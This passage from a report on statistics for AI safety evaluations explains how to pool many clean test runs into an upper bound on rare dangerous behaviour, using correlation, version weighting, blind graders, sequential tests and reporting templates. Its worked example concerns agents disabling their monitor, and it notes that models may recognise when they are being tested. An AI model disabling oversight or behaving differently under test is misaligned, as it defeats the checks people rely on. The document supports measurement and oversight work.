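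The third step is to choose ρ, the correlation between trials in the same evaluation, ideally by measuring it for a milder failure in the same tests. Evaluators should set ρ before they see the results, because re-estimating it after a single failure can lower the bound. With ρ = 0.1, 250 trials without a failure count as about 30.7 independent trials under the beta-binomial model. Forty such evaluations count as about 1,230 independent trials, which gives a bound of 0.24 percent.

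Fourth, the evaluators discount older versions. Ten evaluations tested the current model and thirty tested its predecessors. Weighting each of those thirty at 0.2 is defensible if the rate has risen no more than fivefold since the earlier versions. The pool now counts as 10 + 30 × 0.2 = 16 evaluations, or about 490 independent runs, and the bound is 0.61 percent.

Fifth, they allow for misses. Suppose each evaluation has an independent 50 percent chance of being unable to register the behavior, perhaps because its grader reads only the agent's final answer. Let q be the chance that a working evaluation comes back clean. Any given evaluation then comes back clean with probability 0.5 + 0.5q, and the bound is the rate at which

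(0.5 + 0.5q)^16 = 0.05

This gives q = 0.659. A working evaluation counts as 30.7 independent runs, so q is roughly e^(−30.7μ), where μ is the average rate. Solving for μ gives 1.36 percent. Halving the 16 evaluations to 8 gives 1.22 percent, but this is right only if the evaluators know which half are blind, for instance after running a positive control on each one. Otherwise, they also have to allow for the possibility that more than half are blind.

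The last step is to convert the test bound into a deployment bound. The 1.36 percent is a bound on the average rate over evaluations like these. If no situation is more than twice as common in deployment as in the tests, the deployment bound is 2.7 percent. If another 1 percent of deployment consists of situations that the tests never include, the bound rises to 3.7 percent. Evaluators who can't defend such assumptions should report 1.36 percent as a bound on the test rate only.

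| Allowance added | Independent trials with the same bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| Rates vary between evaluations (ρ = 0.1) | 1,230 | 0.24% |
| Thirty evaluations of older versions count at 0.2 | 490 | 0.61% |
| Each evaluation has a 50% chance of being blind | 220 | 1.36% |

Pooling still helps, even though the pool is worth fewer independent trials than the 250 in a single evaluation. The same doubts apply to a single evaluation, and if it has a 50 percent chance of being blind, a clean result from it alone gives no bound. Under these assumptions, it takes five clean evaluations of the current model to get any bound below 100 percent.

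### Varying the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | 95% upper bound on the test rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| ρ is 0.01 | 0.33% |
| ρ is 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Older versions count in full | 0.51% |
| Older versions count at 1/18 | 2.0% |
| Older versions don't count | 2.4% |
| Each evaluation has a 20% chance of being blind | 0.78% |
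| Each evaluation has an 80% chance of being blind | 6.2% |
| There is also a 4% chance that all forty are blind together | 2.2% |
| There is also a 5% chance that all forty are blind together | 100% |

The assumption about blindness has the least support. Evaluators can measure ρ on milder failures, and OpenAI's production data give some idea of how much rates change between versions. (The weight of 1/18 allows for the largest increase in those data.) The 50 percent chance of blindness is a guess, and so is the assumption that the evaluations go blind independently. Forty evaluations may well share a grader, and they all test models that may recognize a test. The last two rows show how much the bound depends on this. The evaluators can report a bound of 1.4 percent only if they are confident that no single fault affects the whole pool.

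### Adding evaluations as they arrive

So far we have assumed that the pool is complete. In practice, new evaluations keep arriving, and evaluators often decide whether to run more after seeing the first results. This can invalidate an ordinary bound.

In their ICML 2026 paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators set a threshold rate p₀ and may conclude that the true rate is lower if they see so few successes that the result would be improbable at p₀. The paper derives exact tests and their power, meaning the chance that a model whose true rate is below the threshold will pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their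 policy claims.

For a threshold of 1 percent, the smallest valid test requires 299 clean trials, and a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would fail it 26 percent of the time. A test of 473 trials that allows one event is just as strict at the threshold, but the same model would fail it only 8 percent of the time. Evaluators cannot validly switch from the first test to the second after seeing a failure, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

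The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to capability claims, lets evaluators check the results after every trial. They choose a rate p₁ below the claimed bound p₀ and track the probability of the results under p₁ divided by their probability under p₀. Each clean trial multiplies this ratio by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), and each event multiplies it by p₁/p₀. If the ratio reaches 20, they stop and conclude that the rate is below p₀. If it falls below a lower limit, they stop and drop the claim.

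With p₀ at 1 percent and p₁ at 0.1 percent, 332 clean trials are enough. One event cuts the ratio to a tenth of its value and raises the required total to 587 trials, unless the ratio hits the lower limit first. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That saving must be relative to larger tests that tolerate some events, like the one with 473 trials, because no valid procedure can stop before 299 clean trials. A model at the threshold would pass a shorter clean run more than 5 percent of the time.

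ter Schure and Grünwald (2025), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, extend this idea to whole collections of studies. They describe the ratio as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In a fair game the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most one in 20, no matter when the gambler stops or who decides to play another round. Analysts can therefore update the pool after each study, and nobody has to control how large the studies are or how many there will be.

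Their main example is the trials of COVID-19 vaccines, in which US regulators wanted evidence that a vaccine was more than 30 percent effective. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had 8 infections in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so a one-euro bet that the vaccine exceeded that threshold would have grown to about 118 million euros. For a weaker vaccine, with 83 infections against 145, the same bet would have grown to 1.84 euros. By the usual method, the second trial failed, and its researchers could not have added more data without exceeding the permitted error rate. With the betting method, they could stake the 1.84 euros on the next trial.

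For independent safety trials, the method loosens the bound only slightly. If the gambler stakes everything on there being no failures (p₁ = 0), 10,000 clean trials give the familiar bound of 0.030 percent, but the gambler loses everything after a single failure. Setting p₁ to a tenth of p₀ raises the bound to 0.033 percent, and the gambler can keep betting after a failure. When trials within an evaluation are correlated, each whole evaluation should count as one round of betting.

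### Testing for several behaviors at once

A developer who reports separate 95 percent bounds for ten behaviors has up to a 40 percent chance, if the tests are independent, that at least one bound is too low. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include two corrections for this problem. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of behaviors. With ten behaviors, each bound is allowed an error of 0.5 percent, and 10,000 independent clean trials give an upper bound of 0.053 percent instead of 0.030 percent. The Simes correction is more lenient. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares the i-th of m with an error of 5 × i/m percent. On its own, though, it shows only that at least one of the ten behaviors is below its threshold, not that all of them are.

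Whether evaluators need to correct for multiple tests depends on the decision the tests inform. If the developer will release the model only when it passes all ten tests, each test can keep its full 5 percent error rate. To be released, a model with a dangerous capability would have to pass the test for that capability, which it will do at most 5 percent of the time.

### Planning evaluations so that they can be pooled

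In a *prospective meta-analysis*, medical researchers agree to combine their studies before any study has results. They fix the hypotheses, the studies and the method of analysis in advance, so an inconvenient result can't influence which studies they include.

Seidler, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the advantages of conducting a prospective meta-analysis (PMA)*, measured what such an agreement changed in four trials on preventing obesity in young children that had begun separately. Before the agreement, only 2 of 11 kinds of outcome (such as weight, diet and sleep) were due to be measured in all four trials. Afterwards, 10 were measured in all four. The combined data had an 83 percent chance of detecting the effect on body mass, compared with 16 to 35 percent for the individual trials.

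The agreement was loose, since only 7 percent of the exact questions and instruments were the same in all four trials and 59 percent appeared in just one. For example, one trial might measure physical activity by hours of play outside and another by readings from an activity monitor. AI laboratories could easily make the same mistake by agreeing to test for "sabotage" without agreeing on what the grader should count. Collaboration also meant more work, since the average number of outcome categories per trial rose from seven to eleven.

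The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators, recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders across models but adapting prompts to each model when testing what it can do. In a pool, however, a common grader could miss the same behaviors in every evaluation. Laboratories could get most of the benefit of a common grader by sharing the written scoring rule and having two different graders apply it to a sample of runs.

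The same document notes that more diverse test items reduce the risk that shared quirks affect the results. In the worked example, spreading the 10,000 runs over 400 evaluations of 25, with the same share of runs on older versions, would lower the final bound from 1.36 to 0.31 percent, provided that the new evaluations differ and each has its own independent chance of being blind. Running each of the original forty evaluations ten times as often, for 100,000 runs in total, would lower it only to 0.82 percent. But new evaluations take more work than repeat runs, because somebody has to build them.

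Sharing results trial by trial would let analysts check such assumptions. A useful record would give each run's outcome, prompt family, model version and grader. Analysts could then measure ρ on mild failures and notice when two laboratories had used the same prompts. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes a suitable family of statistical methods, logistic mixed models and their relatives, which separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions on the first task and more between attempts at the same question on the second. Adding questions would therefore improve an estimate more on the first task than on the second.

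Preregistration guards against later changes to the list of evaluations. A laboratory that doesn't want to reveal its plan yet can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the plan, then release the plan later so that anyone can check that it hasn't changed. The laboratory would also have to say how many plans it has registered, or it could quietly drop those that went badly.

### What to put in the report

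Kaur offers a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each type of harm and each model. Evaluators record the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and events, the number of responses per prompt, and ρ. They then give two upper bounds, one exact and one adjusted for clustering. They also state how often their procedure succeeds against a model known to have the capability and against an acceptable one. Other fields cover the prior odds, the relative severity of a wrong release, and how far the test inputs are from each kind of use in deployment.

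Most of this information already exists when an evaluation ends, as Kaur notes. However, the template's likelihood ratio uses the full number of trials, so it overstates the evidence when trials are correlated. The template also covers only one evaluation, so a pooled report needs to add the evaluations with missing results, the weight given to each earlier version, the graders and environments that several evaluations share, and the assumed chance that none of the evaluations can detect the behavior.

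For the worked example, the summary might read as follows:

> We recorded no cases of an agent disabling its monitor in 10,000 runs, of which 2,500 used the current model. With 95 percent confidence, the average rate in tests of this kind is below about 1.4 percent. To calculate this bound, we assumed a correlation of 0.1 within evaluations, at most a fivefold increase in the rate since earlier versions, and an independent 50 percent chance that each evaluation could not detect the behavior. If one fault could have hidden the behavior from every evaluation, these results may give no bound.

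Other standards address some of the same issues. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers are asked to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They are also asked which results would have ruled the capability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

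These documents leave gaps where guidance on pooled bounds is most needed. The International Network's document excludes red-teaming, agent evaluations, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a voluntary draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks.

Current reporting falls well short even of the simpler standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on AI benchmarks in general, not only safety benchmarks. For 96.5 percent of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than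 the paper's 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases.

Medicine's experience suggests that publishing a template won't fix this quickly. CONSORT, the main standard for reporting randomized trials, had only one item on harms in 2001, so an extension devoted to harms followed in 2004. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* reviewed 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that the median trial met 33 percent of the harms criteria and that 26 trials reported no harms data. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found a median of 50 percent across eight trials. Journals or regulators would probably improve reporting more by refusing incomplete reports than by lengthening the checklist.

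### Costs and objections

The calculation above needs only each evaluation's counts and model version, plus the assumptions, so evaluators can pool results without sharing prompts. Confidentiality is an obstacle to sharing them, since the prompts in a weapons evaluation may themselves be dangerous and a company may not want rivals to study its tests. *Protocol for a sequential, prospective meta-analysis to describe coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* took a similar approach, letting sites that studied pregnant women keep their own protocols and contribute either summary estimates or anonymized individual records.

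Counts alone won't reveal duplicate prompts or a shared grader, so someone outside the company has to see the details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A refusal to share details also deserves attention. *Budesonide and Surfactant Therapy Versus Surfactant Alone on Incidence of Lung Disease*, a protocol for pooling trials in premature babies, cites evidence that studies which don't share individual data may be at higher risk of bias.

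Openness can also make the tests less reliable. ISED warns that published test sets may end up in the training data of later models, and recommends withholding some of each set. It adds that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. A pooled bound would be easy to game. If a regulator accepted any bound below 1 percent, a developer with a bound of 1.4 percent could qualify by assuming a ρ of 0.01, without running any new tests. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the assumptions, or the developer should have to commit to them before testing.

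Evaluators who report 0.03 percent are also making judgments. They are assuming that ρ is zero, that old versions are as informative as the new one and that no test is blind, and these assumptions are harder to defend than the ones in the worked example. Some critics may still object that a number built on so many judgments is worse than none, but a fairer criticism is that "1.36 percent" looks far more precise than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and documenting the assumptions behind them. In the worked example, "a few percent at most, if no fault is common to all the tests" conveys about as much as the evidence supports.

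Readers may still mistake a published bound for a guarantee. With a bound of 1.4 percent, a million runs could include 14,000 in which an agent disabled its monitor, so the bound would not justify a release if even one such case is unacceptable. Some harms may be too rare for any feasible number of clean trials to be informative. For these, under Kaur's template, evaluators should state that clean results can't certify the model and name the other evidence they are relying on.
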